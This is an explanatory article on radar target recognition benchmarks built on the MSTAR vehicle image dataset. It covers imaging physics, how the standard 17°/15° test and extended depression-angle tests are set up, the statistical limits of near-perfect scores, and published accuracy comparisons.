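# Standard and extended operating conditions as tests of radar target recognition

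## Radar images of vehicles, the MSTAR data and the idea of an operating condition

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It supplies its own illumination, so it works at night and through cloud, and armed forces use it to look for vehicles. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of interest in these images and names their type. This work is slow when people do it. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, by Novak, Owirka and colleagues, is an account of a system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It describes a typical team of seven image analysts and one supervisor who spend about thirty minutes on a target report.

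Researchers test most of this software on one public set of images from a 1990s US programme, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). In the standard test, a recogniser trains on images of ten vehicle types and then identifies the vehicles in a second, closely similar set. In extended tests, the second set differs from the first in the angle of the radar, the individual vehicle, the position of its turret, or how much of the vehicle the beam reaches. Any of these differences can change the image a good deal, because a radar image of a vehicle has little in common with a photograph.

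### How the picture forms

An aircraft flies past a scene and sends radar pulses sideways and down. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever returned it. To separate objects that lie at the same distance, the radar stores the strength and phase of every echo along the flight path, and a processor combines the record as if one very long antenna had received it all. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of the field, give the two limits on detail, along the line of sight (range) and across it:

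$$\Delta_{\text{range}} \approx \frac{c}{2B} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{\lambda}{2\Psi}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $B$ the bandwidth of the pulse, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $\Psi$ the width of the beam in radians. For a radar flying straight past, $\Psi$ is also the angle through which it illuminates any one point. *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022) reports that the MSTAR radar worked at 9.60 GHz with a bandwidth of 0.591 GHz, which makes the wavelength about 3.1 cm and the limit on range resolution about 25 cm. The published resolution is 0.3047 m, or one foot, in both directions; processors usually smooth the raw data, which reduces sharpness somewhat. Resolving one foot across the line of sight requires illuminating each point through an angle of about 3°. Neither formula includes distance, so a tank covers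 the same number of pixels whether it is near or far.

The metal skin of a vehicle reflects a 3 cm radar wave almost like a mirror. A flat plate reflects the pulse away from the radar and appears dark unless it faces the radar squarely, while a corner where plates meet can reflect the pulse straight back. The image therefore consists mainly of bright spots, called scattering centres, with no clear outline. Behind them is a black shadow where the vehicle blocked the beam, and around both is clutter, which is echoes from the ground, trees and other surroundings.

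Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, set out the usual mathematical model of this. The total echo is a sum over scattering centres, each with its own position and shape:

$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_i A_i\left(j\frac{f}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i} e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)}\;\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L_i\sin(\varphi-\bar\varphi_i)\right)e^{-2\pi f\gamma_i\sin\varphi}$$

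Here $f$ is the frequency, $f_c$ is the radar's centre frequency and $\varphi$ is the viewing direction. Each scattering centre has an amplitude $A_i$, a position $(x_i, y_i)$, a length $L_i$, an orientation $\bar\varphi_i$, and an exponent $\alpha_i$ that depends on its geometry (1 for a corner of two or three plates, 0 for a sphere). The last factor, which contains $\gamma_i$, describes how a small centre's echo varies with angle.

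The sinc factor and the phase term in the formula explain most of the trouble with viewing angle. At the MSTAR wavelength, the sinc factor makes the echo from a straight edge two metres long drop to zero once the vehicle turns a little under half a degree away from square-on. Since each image spans about 3°, such an edge appears and disappears over a few degrees of rotation, whereas a small corner, with $L_i = 0$, lasts much longer. The phase term matters when two centres share a pixel. If one moves 8 mm (a quarter of a wavelength) further from the radar relative to the other, their echoes go from reinforcing to cancelling. O'Sullivan, DeVore and colleagues (2001), in *SAR ATR performance using a conditionally Gaussian model*, link distances of about a wavelength on the target to speckle, the grainy variation that runs through every SAR image. As a vehicle turns, one part of it also hides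 another, an effect that a sum with fixed amplitudes leaves out.

### The angles, the chip and the score

Three angles describe the geometry of an airborne radar imaging a vehicle on flat ground. The depression angle is the angle between the horizontal and a straight line from the aircraft to the vehicle. The azimuth angle, or aspect angle, is the direction from which the beam meets the vehicle, anywhere from 0° to 360°, and it changes as the vehicle turns on the spot. The squint angle measures how far the beam points ahead of or behind a right angle to the flight path.

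Depression angle affects both the length of a vehicle's shadow and the position of its roof in the image. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$, where $\theta$ is the depression angle, so a roof two metres up casts a shadow of about 6.5 m at 17° and 2 m at 45°. SAR sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a vehicle is nearer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so the roof appears shifted toward the radar. Along the line of sight the shift is $h\sin\theta$, which is about 0.6 m at 17° and 1.4 m at 45°, or about two resolution cells and between four and five cells respectively at one-foot resolution. Radar engineers call this effect layover when it places one object's echo on top of another's.

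A complete recognition system works in stages. A pre-screener scans the whole scene for candidate spots, a second stage discards those that are only clutter, and a classifier identifies the rest. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. Most work on MSTAR concerns the classifier alone. Its input is a chip, a small image cut out around one vehicle, often 128 × 128 pixels, and its accuracy is the share of test chips it identifies correctly. El-Darymli and colleagues warn that designing a classifier in isolation presumes well-cut chips, and that the classifier's performance can be dramatically different when the earlier stages fail to deliver them.

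### The MSTAR programme and its public release

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the Air Force Research Laboratory jointly sponsored MSTAR. Sandia National Laboratories flew the radar on a Twin Otter aircraft. It worked in X band, at frequencies around 10 GHz. According to *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021), it ran in spotlight mode, keeping its beam on one patch of ground, and sent and received only horizontally polarised waves. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross on the Air Force side, has the best inventory of the public data and describes a package of test software built around it. It dates the first collection to September 1995, near Huntsville, Alabama, and the second to November 1996, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.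 Other dates also circulate, such as 1998 in *Graph-based Active Learning*.

The public release filled seven CDs and contains 17,096 target chips at one-foot resolution. The chips cover all 360° of azimuth, mainly at depression angles of 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°. Of these, 2,539 show Slicy, a test object that most researchers leave out, and the other 14,557 show ten vehicle types. The table totals Wise and colleagues' counts by type; a serial number identifies each individual vehicle.

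| Type | Kind of vehicle | Individual vehicles | Chips, all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | tank | 11 | 6,694 |
| BMP-2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 1,285 |
| BRDM-2 | scout car | 1 | 1,415 |
| ZSU-23-4 | anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 1,401 |
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 1,164 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 1 | 573 |
| ZIL-131 | truck | 1 | 573 |
| T-62 | tank | 1 | 572 |
| BTR-60 | armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 451 |
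| BTR-70 | armoured personnel carrier | 1 | 429 |

T-72s account for 46% of the vehicle chips in the public release. Eight of the ten types are represented by a single physical vehicle, so for those eight nobody can use the public data to tell whether a classifier recognises the type or only that one vehicle. Only four vehicles (the 2S1, the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23-4 and one T-72) have images at 30° and 45°. Three of those four also appear with parts moved, in 743 chips altogether. Any extended test built from the public release has to draw on these vehicles and images.

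Each file stores the magnitude and phase of the image, but most users discard the phase. *New SAR target recognition* gives the usual reason, that phase is random and uniformly distributed. El-Darymli and colleagues dispute this for fine-resolution images of vehicles, where cavities in the metal leave a usable pattern in the phase. The release also includes 100 clutter scenes from the first collection. In these scenes, a standard pre-screener produced 1,160 "target-like" false alarms from objects such as trees, rocks and buildings.

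Researchers quickly began using the data. A bibliography from the Air Force's Sensor Data Management System (SDMS), *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), includes conference papers from as early as 1997, and Wise and colleagues put the number of papers in it at 150. The SDMS site still offers the data, as its *Available Data* shows. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes MSTAR as a key benchmark for academic research over three decades and uses it to test a large language-vision model, a type that did not exist when the data were collected.

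### Operating conditions, standard and extended

An operating condition is any fact about the target, scene or sensor that changes the image without changing the correct label. Wise and colleagues sort the conditions in the public data into three groups. Target conditions include differences between individual vehicles, differences between versions of a type, moved parts and added equipment. Sensor conditions are depression angle and any artificial noise. The only environment condition is which of the two collections an image came from. Wise and colleagues assumed that this made no significant difference when they divided the data into test missions, but they report no experiment to support the assumption. They also count how often each type appears as a target condition, although this affects the number of mistakes a recogniser makes rather than any single image.

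The phrase "extended operating conditions" goes back to the programme itself. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, a tutorial that appeared five months before the second collection, explain the set of conditions against which MSTAR would develop and test its algorithms. Besides the full 360° of azimuth over a range of depression angles, they list:

- variations in squint angle;
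- target articulation (movement of a vehicle's own parts, such as a turned turret) and configuration (parts added or removed, such as fuel drums);
- obscuration, through occlusion, where something stands between target and radar, or through layover;
- variability among vehicles of one class.

Keydel and colleagues write that the programme designed these conditions to reflect "real-world battlefield scenarios", and that the conditions can greatly change a target's signature, the pattern of echoes used to distinguish it from other targets. They illustrate the effect of each category with synthetic images.

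Later authors use the term in a relative sense. For El-Darymli and colleagues, a standard operating condition (SOC) holds when test conditions are similar or very near to those in training, and an extended operating condition (EOC) holds when they differ. The two usages classify some conditions differently. The 1996 list includes full azimuth coverage, but no MSTAR user would now call it extended, because the training images already cover the circle. Likewise, a chip taken at 30° is an extended test for a recogniser trained at 17° but a standard one for a recogniser trained at 30°. El-Darymli and colleagues add that standard conditions "will not often persist" in any real-world scenario, and that a target's signature can change so much that it resembles that of another class of target under other conditions.

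Two items on the 1996 list, squint angle and obscuration, have no entry among the target chips in Wise and colleagues' inventory. The vehicles in the public data stand in the open, so researchers who want images of hidden ones usually blank out part of a chip. Other MSTAR data probably exist. Wise and colleagues describe their package as filled with "completely unsequestered data", which implies that the Air Force holds back a sequestered portion so that developers cannot tune their software to it, but they do not describe what that portion contains. The programme's evaluators published experiments on sensitivity to extended conditions in 1998.

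### Predicting a signature or storing one

Keydel and colleagues also argued that a model-based recogniser can handle new situations without retraining, whereas one that compares each new image with stored examples covers only the conditions in those examples. A model-based recogniser holds a description of the vehicle and forms a hypothesis, such as a T-72 seen from 40° with its turret turned by 20°. It then computes the signature that this hypothesis implies, compares it with the image, and revises the hypothesis. Keydel and colleagues had a stake in this argument, since MSTAR was itself a programme to advance model-based recognition.

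As a rough illustration, a store covering one vehicle at 360 azimuths, four depression angles and twelve turret positions, with and without fuel drums, would need 34,560 images, more than twice the number of vehicle chips in the whole public release. El-Darymli and colleagues call this a "combinatorial explosion" and prefer the model-based approach for the same reason.

The weak point is the prediction. The same survey calls the accuracy of electromagnetic simulators questionable at fine resolution and for complicated objects such as vehicles, partly because the computer-aided design (CAD) models they use contain errors, and partly because a simulator has to follow waves that bounce between the target, the ground and nearby objects. If 8 mm is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation, a CAD model has to be very accurate. The Air Force Research Laboratory later released matched pairs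 of simulated and measured images so that researchers could work on the gap between them, but *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* says that early work with the pairs has "not conclusively solved this problem". The idea is still used in another form. Sandia presents an identifier that trains entirely on signatures simulated from CAD models and covers 34 military ground vehicles. Its simulator fills the store in advance instead of running while the recogniser examines an image.

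### Families of recogniser

Five families of recogniser account for most of the results on MSTAR. Template matching compares a chip with stored reference images of each type and picks the closest, as the Lincoln Laboratory classifier does. Sparse representation reconstructs the chip as a weighted sum of a few training chips and picks the type whose chips give the smallest error. Scattering-centre matching extracts the positions and strengths of the bright points and pairs them with those expected for each type. A convolutional network learns layers of small image filters from labelled chips, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. A transformer is a network that weighs every patch of an image against every other. A pretrained one, such as *SARATR-X* (2024), trains first on a large set of unlabelled radar images, then on the labelled vehicles.

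Scattering-centre matching can take its expected points from a physical model of the vehicle. The other four rely on example images, which on MSTAR are normally the measured chips in the training set. Keydel and colleagues expected methods of this kind to struggle, which is one reason to run the extended tests on them.

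## The standard test: training at 17° and testing at 15°

Researchers normally run the standard test on a recogniser built for MSTAR before any extended one. They train it on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and then count how many of the 15° chips it identifies correctly. Every test chip shows a type that also appears in the training set, so the recogniser never has to reject a chip as an unknown type. Random guessing among ten types gives an accuracy of 10%.

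### Procedure and chip counts

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a typical recent run. The vehicle chips in the public release vary in size, so Shaya cropped each to its central 128 × 128 pixels, then took the logarithm of the magnitude. Shaya used a tenth of the 17° chips for validation, to choose which stage of training to keep. The recogniser was ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs, and it went through the training chips 30 times. Shaya ran the finished network once on the 15° chips and repeated the whole procedure three times with different random starting points.

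Two ten-class versions of the test are in common use. The smaller one uses one physical vehicle of each type. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the number of chips for each vehicle, and their counts match Wise and colleagues' inventory.

| Type | Serial number | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | B01 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP-2 | 9563 | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM-2 | E71 | 298 | 274 |
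| BTR-60 | K10YT7532 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR-70 | C71 | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | 92V13015 | 299 | 274 |
| T-62 | A51 | 299 | 273 |
| T-72 | 132 | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL-131 | E12 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU-23-4 | D08 | 299 | 274 |
| **Total** | | **2,747** | **2,425** |

Even this version varies by a few chips from paper to paper. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) has 196 test chips for the BMP-2, which fits a different vehicle, serial number C21, and brings the total to 2,426. *SAVERS* (2018) drops five BTR-60 chips and adds an eleventh class made of clutter chips, so its recogniser can label a chip as containing no vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's list of the types in this version leaves out the BRDM-2, probably by oversight.

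The larger version adds two more BMP-2s (9566 and C21) and two more T-72s (812 and S7) in both training and testing. A three-class version keeps only the BMP-2 and T-72, which each have several vehicles in this set, and the BTR-70.

| Version | Physical vehicles | Training chips | Test chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types, one BMP-2 and one T-72 | 10 | 2,747 | 2,425 |
| Ten types, three BMP-2s and three T-72s | 14 | 3,671 | 3,203 |
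| BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, same seven vehicles | 7 | 1,622 | 1,365 |

The larger version uses all the BMP-2 serial numbers but only three of the eleven T-72s in the public release, although Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe it as using all serial numbers. *Graph-based Active Learning* describes the test in the opposite direction, with training at 15° and testing at 17°, on the same 6,874 chips as the larger version.

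### Where the protocol comes from

Shaya credits the standard protocols to a 1998 conference paper by Timothy Ross and four co-authors, *Standard SAR ATR evaluation experiments using the MSTAR public release data set*. The paper proposes principles for testing on the public data and reports an experiment that follows them. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf instead cite the 1996 tutorial by Keydel and colleagues and a 1997 paper on evaluation by Ross and others. The tutorial could be the source of the ideas, but it appeared before the second MSTAR collection, so it can hardly have specified how to divide the finished set of chips.

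Ross also worked on the programme's internal evaluations. Ross and Mossing (1999) report that people in the MSTAR programme had come to understand better what an independent evaluation requires. The public test has little of that independence, because anyone who downloads the data has the test chips and their labels. A researcher can test twenty designs and publish the best result. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf consider this kind of evaluation unrealistic for that reason, and suggest a fixed benchmark whose test labels stay secret.

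### What changes between training and test

At 15° the radar views the vehicle two degrees less steeply than at 17°. For a vehicle two metres high, this lengthens the shadow by about a metre and moves the roof by about 7 cm in the image, less than a quarter of a resolution cell. Individual pixels can change more, because two degrees are enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation when two scattering centres share a pixel and one sits about 23 cm higher than the other. The test chips are new measurements with a similar overall pattern, so memorised pixel values would be of limited help in recognising them.

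Nearly everything else stays the same. The standard test, as *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) defines it, uses vehicles with the same serial numbers as in training. In the smaller version, the T-72 is a single tank, with the same dents and fittings at both angles. The radar, its resolution and its polarisation do not change.

Azimuth hardly changes either. If the 299 training chips of the 2S1 are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 1.2° apart, and every test chip is within 0.6° of a training chip of the same vehicle. For the T-72, which has 232 training chips, the gap is at most about 0.8°. The radar gathers each image over an arc of about 3°, so most of a test chip's arc overlaps that of some training chip. Shaya regards chips of one vehicle at neighbouring azimuths as near-duplicates, so never splits chips at random. The 17°/15° split is better than a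 random one because it at least ensures that no test chip has a training neighbour from the same depression angle.

As far as the inventory shows, the training and test images also share the same ground. Wise and colleagues label each group of images by collection and scene, and in each collection all the 15° and 17° images come from a single scene. The shared ground affects the score. When Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every chip and retrained the network on the remaining strip of clutter, the network still identified 73.3% of the test chips.

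Finally, every vehicle sits in the centre of its chip, which a real pre-screener would not guarantee. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) removes this advantage by making ten randomly shifted copies of every chip in both the training and test sets, to bring the task closer to real use.

Researchers disagree about how much difficulty the two-degree change adds. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) says that it requires a network to generalise better, because the training and test images were not taken under the same conditions. Wise and colleagues apparently considered it minor. Their test software starts from 72 chips of a single T-72 at 17°, and they call the first test after that "Benign". It uses chips from 15° to 17°, in conditions they describe as similar to those in training. Wise and colleagues are probably right, since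 many different methods overcome the change almost completely.

### One vehicle of a type or three

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf averaged the published scores for both ten-class versions, regardless of method or chip size. The average was 99.1% with one BMP-2 and one T-72, and 96.5% with three of each. These averages correspond to about 22 wrong answers on 2,425 chips and about 112 on 3,203.

They consider the larger version harder, with good reason, because a recogniser has to put three somewhat different tanks under one label while still telling them apart from a T-62. Methods that discard detail are affected most. Convolutional networks beat sparse representation by about 4 points on the larger version, compared with 0.7 points on the smaller one. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf attribute the 4-point gap to the way sparse methods shrink the image before building their store of examples.

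Part of the difference between the averages comes from the mix of vehicles in each test. BMP-2s and T-72s make up 16% of the test chips in the smaller version and 36% in the larger. Suppose a recogniser identifies 95% of the chips of those two types and 99.5% of the rest in both versions. It would score 98.8% on the smaller test and 97.9% on the larger. The averages also come from different collections of papers, so the gap would widen or narrow if one collection used stronger methods.

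Newer results suggest that the methods mattered a good deal. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 99.1% on the larger version, the same as the older average on the smaller one. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, also scored 99.1%. Both scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between runs.

The three best methods in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison are the same on the three-class and ten-class versions. The seven vehicles in the three-class version also appear in the ten-class version, which suggests that distinguishing BMP-2s, BTR-70s and T-72s determines much of the ranking on the larger test, and that the other seven types affect it less.

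### Scores close to the ceiling

Zhou and colleagues write that evaluation on MSTAR and on a similarly popular set of ship images is "approaching saturation". They collected standard-test scores from the original papers, preferring methods that used the same training and test sets. The selection below also gives the number of errors each score would mean in a test of 2,425 chips.

| Year | Method | Accuracy | Wrong chips out of 2,425 |
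|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Support vector machine | 90.00% | 242 |
| 2001 | Conditionally Gaussian model | 97.18% | 68 |
| 2007 | AdaBoost | 92.00% | 194 |
| 2016 | A-ConvNets | 99.13% | 21 |
| 2020 | FEC | 99.59% | 10 |
| 2023 | HDANet | 99.64% | 9 |
| 2025 | MMFF | 99.95% | 1 |

The conditionally Gaussian model, which describes statistically how each pixel varies, passed 97% without a neural network, fifteen years before the first network in the table. A-ConvNets, a convolutional network that omits densely connected layers so that it has fewer parameters to learn from limited data, removed most of the remaining errors. It still misclassified about twenty chips, which is all that later methods have had left to improve on.

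Some of the gaps are smaller than one chip. Zhou and colleagues also list a 2022 network at 99.58%, 0.01 percentage points below FEC. On 2,425 test chips, that is about a quarter of a chip, so the difference can only come from rounding, averaging over several runs or a slightly different test set. Zhou and colleagues warn that high scores often reflect optimisation for this dataset more than practical performance.

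### How much a few chips can tell

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent chips, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.991$ and $n = 2{,}425$, this gives ±0.38 percentage points. The interval is somewhat lopsided this close to 100%, and Wilson's formula, which is more accurate here, puts it at roughly 98.6% to 99.4%. A new method that gains 0.3 points classifies about seven more chips correctly, and its score still lies inside the old method's interval.

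That alone does not settle whether the new method is better. Both methods are usually tested on the same chips, so it also matters which chips each one gets wrong. Suppose the old method makes 22 errors and the new one makes 15. If those 15 are all among the old 22, the new method has corrected seven errors and added none. If two equally good methods disagreed on seven chips, one or the other would be right on all seven only about one time in 64. If the two lists of errors do not overlap, the new method has corrected 22 errors and added 15, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the lists of errors to tell them apart.

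A larger test would help, but MSTAR has too few chips for one that is large enough. If the two methods' errors are independent, a gain of 0.3 points near 99% accuracy would need about 6,400 test chips to be statistically significant. The whole public release has only about 5,400 vehicle chips at 15°, including all eleven T-72s, which would make up most of the test.

The formula also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that chips are independent. Neighbouring chips of one vehicle are near-duplicates, and a recogniser that fails at one azimuth will often fail at the next. If errors came in runs of three, the interval would widen to about ±0.65 points. The interval also describes only how the score might vary over other images of the same ten vehicles, so it does not show how well the recogniser would do on a different vehicle.

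Publishing the best result can also make luck look like progress. If twenty methods all had a true accuracy of 99.1% and their errors fell at random, the luckiest would be expected to score about 99.5%. Chance cannot explain the whole rise in Zhou and colleagues' list, because the drop from 21 errors to one is far too large, but it could easily explain the order of neighbouring entries.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a weak class. Twenty-two errors spread over ten types matter little, but if all of them were on the BTR-70, accuracy for that vehicle would be 89% while overall accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

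### A check that a method works, or a ranking

The standard test is still useful as a check that a new method works at all, and some researchers use it that way. Shaya trained a small convolutional network from scratch on the larger version, and it reached only 80.6%. The designer of a method with that score should find the problem before trying a harder test, because the method makes mistakes on vehicles it has already seen from almost the same direction. Passing is weaker evidence, because a recogniser can pass by learning the vehicles or partly by learning the ground around them, and the score does not distinguish the two.

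The standard test no longer distinguishes between good methods. Shaya's two large networks, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, both score 99.1% on it. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scores 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%, so they differ considerably in how much they can extract from the background.

The standard split can still distinguish between methods if the task is made harder in another way. *Graph-based Active Learning* uses the split to study how a recogniser performs when only some of the training chips are labelled and the recogniser chooses which ones. With few enough labels, methods make enough errors for the same 2,425 or 3,203 test chips to separate them again. The standard score also serves as the baseline for extended tests, where an uncertainty of 0.4 points does not matter when the question is whether accuracy falls by ten points or thirty.

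## Larger changes of depression angle

The standard test changes the depression angle by 2°. The most common extended test keeps the 17° training chips but uses test chips taken at 30° or 45°, a change of 13° or 28°. Most of the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared correctly identify about 98% of the 30° chips but only about three quarters of the 45° chips.

### Slant range and ground range

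A radar measures distance along its line of sight, which engineers call slant range. Software can leave the image in slant range, or stretch it so that distances match those on flat ground (ground range). The choice affects how far layover shifts a raised point towards the radar. In an aerial photograph, as Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains, the shift is away from the sensor. For a point at height $h$ and a depression angle $\theta$, the radar shift is

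$$\text{slant range: } h\sin\theta \qquad\qquad \text{ground range: } h\tan\theta$$

The shadow is shorter in a slant-range image than on the ground. *Proceedings of Symposium on Remote Sensing and Photo Interpretation (Volume 2)* gives its slant-range length behind the object's base as $h\cos^2\theta/\sin\theta$.

The MSTAR chips are almost certainly slant-range images, because their published resolution of one foot (0.305 m) would not be possible in ground range at a depression angle of 45°. The radar's bandwidth limits slant-range resolution to about 0.25 m. Converting to ground range divides that limit by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the depression angle, so at 45° it would be 0.36 m even with no smoothing.

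### A point two metres above the ground

The table gives the results of these formulas for a point two metres above the ground and resolution cells of 0.3 m. The last column gives the apparent length, in slant range, of a six-metre hull that points straight at the radar, which is foreshortened to $6\cos\theta$ metres.

| Depression angle | Shift towards radar, slant range | Shift towards radar, ground range | Shadow behind the base, slant range | Six-metre hull, slant range |
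|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.52 m (1.7 cells) | 0.54 m | 7.2 m (24.0 cells) | 5.80 m (19.3 cells) |
| 17° | 0.58 m (1.9 cells) | 0.61 m | 6.3 m (20.9 cells) | 5.74 m (19.1 cells) |
| 30° | 1.00 m (3.3 cells) | 1.15 m | 3.0 m (10.0 cells) | 5.20 m (17.3 cells) |
| 45° | 1.41 m (4.7 cells) | 2.00 m | 1.4 m (4.7 cells) | 4.24 m (14.1 cells) |

Lowering the depression angle from 17° to 15° changes little except the shadow, which grows by three cells. Raising it from 17° to 45° moves the point by nearly three cells, shortens the hull by five cells and removes three quarters of the shadow.

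The parts of the vehicle move by different amounts in the image because they are at different heights, so a recogniser cannot correct the change by sliding the image back into place. For example, one bright spot might be at the front of the hull at ground level and another at the back, six metres further away and two metres up. The distance between them along the line of sight is $6\cos\theta - 2\sin\theta$, which is 5.2 m at 17° and 2.8 m at 45°. The pattern shrinks by almost eight cells, and no single shift or stretch corrects it for spots at other heights.

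Interference between echoes changes much sooner. Two scattering centres in one pixel go from reinforcing to cancelling between 17° and 15° if their heights differ by 23 cm. Between 17° and 30°, a difference of less than 4 cm is enough, and between 17° and 45°, less than 2 cm. Few pairs of centres on a real vehicle differ in height by less than 2 cm, so the fine pattern of bright and dark pixels at 45° is largely different from the one at 17°.

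### Surfaces that appear and disappear

A flat plate that leans back 17° from the vertical returns a strong echo at a depression angle of 17°, because it then faces the radar squarely. If the plate is perfectly flat and a metre high, its echo drops to zero when the depression angle changes by about 0.9°. Its echo is therefore faint at both 15° and 45°, and another plate with a different slope may return a strong echo instead. Dents and curves on a real vehicle spread the echo over a wider range of angles.

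Echoes from corners persist over a wider range of depression angles, but their strength changes. Where half a metre of flat deck lies in front of an upright plate, waves bounce off the deck onto the plate and back to the radar. At 17° they reach only the bottom 15 cm of the plate, while at 45° they reach the bottom 50 cm, so the echo is stronger at 45°. A steeper view also exposes parts that were in shadow. A turret that rises 0.6 m above the deck hides about 2 m of deck behind it at 17°, but only 0.6 m at 45°.

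In measured images, such echoes can appear or disappear when the azimuth changes by only a few degrees. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) compares simulated and measured images of Slicy, the MSTAR test object, at 45°. When the azimuth changes from about 1° to about 4°, three long scattering centres disappear and only the echoes from the ends of edges remain strong. The measured image also contains a bright spot absent from the simulation, possibly because waves enter the open top of a cylinder on the real object.

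### The two usual protocols

One protocol uses three target types and tests at 30° and 45°, and sometimes also at 15°. The other adds the T-72 and tests only at 30°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both, with the following chips.

| Vehicle | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (30°) | Test chips (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
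| 2S1, serial B01 | 299 | 288 | 303 |
| BRDM-2, serial E71 | 298 | 287 | 303 |
| ZSU-23-4, serial D08 | 299 | 288 | 303 |
| **Three types** | **896** | **863** | **909** |
| T-72, serial A64 | 299 | 288 | not used |
| **Four types** | **1,195** | **1,151** | |

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give lower counts at 45°, with 288 chips of the 2S1 and 287 of the BRDM-2. Those are the 30° counts, probably repeated by mistake. Wise and colleagues' inventory lists 1,164 chips of the 2S1, which is exactly the sum of 299, 274, 288 and 303 chips at the four angles.

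In the three-type protocol, the training and test chips show the same physical vehicles, so the test isolates the effect of the angle fairly well. The four-type protocol has two forms. Fu and colleagues and *Discriminative models for robust image classification* train and test on the same T-72. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) uses 232 training chips of the T-72, the same number as the standard test uses for serial 132, and then tests on serial A64. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) also changes the T-72's serial number between training and testing. In this second form, a wrong answer on the T-72 may be due to the angle, the different tank or both, and the score does not separate them.

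Papers use different names for the same test, so the name alone does not identify it. The four-type test at 30° is called EOC-1 in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), EOC-2 in Fu and colleagues' paper, and EOC-D in *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination*.

The public release also has 45° chips of one T-72, which neither protocol uses. Adding them would give a four-type test at both angles.

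### Eighteen methods at 30° and 45°

In a 2020 survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf collected the accuracy of 18 methods on the three-type protocol. The rows run from most to least accurate at 45°, and the chip size is the side length of the square image that each method used.

| Method | Chip size (pixels) | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse representation, separating out features common to all types | 80 | 98.71% | 91.72% |
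| Sparse representation, then scattering centres for doubtful chips | 128 | 99.07% | 83.39% |
| Low-rank matrix factorisation | 64 | 91.29% | 77.78% |
| Wavelet features on a Grassmann manifold | 64 | 98.20% | 77.70% |
| Compressive sensing, with intensity, outline and azimuth features | 128 | 98.73% | 76.35% |
| Sparse representation, dictionary learned for each type | 64 | 97.02% | 76.03% |
| Sparse representation, weighted regression | 64 | 98.29% | 75.82% |
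| Sparse representation of the target and of the whole chip | 128 | 99.07% | 75.03% |
| Convolutional network, extra training chips built from scattering centres | 128 | 98.61% | 74.48% |
| Sparse representation at several resolutions | 128 | 99.05% | 74.25% |
| Scattering centres combined with image intensity | 128 | 96.76% | 72.12% |
| Sparse representation with lower-resolution copies of training chips | 128 | 98.84% | 72.06% |
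| The same, with principal component analysis | 128 | 98.92% | 71.85% |
| Sparse representation of six views at once | 128 | 97.12% | 71.38% |
| Sparse representation of the chip and its azimuth sensitivity | 128 | 98.72% | 71.25% |
| Convolutional network combined with sparse representation | 80 | 99.61% | 70.87% |
| Compressive sensing, with three sets of statistical features | 128 | 98.84% | 69.31% |
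| Local image features (SIFT) with sparse representation | 128 | 68.58% | 36.32% |

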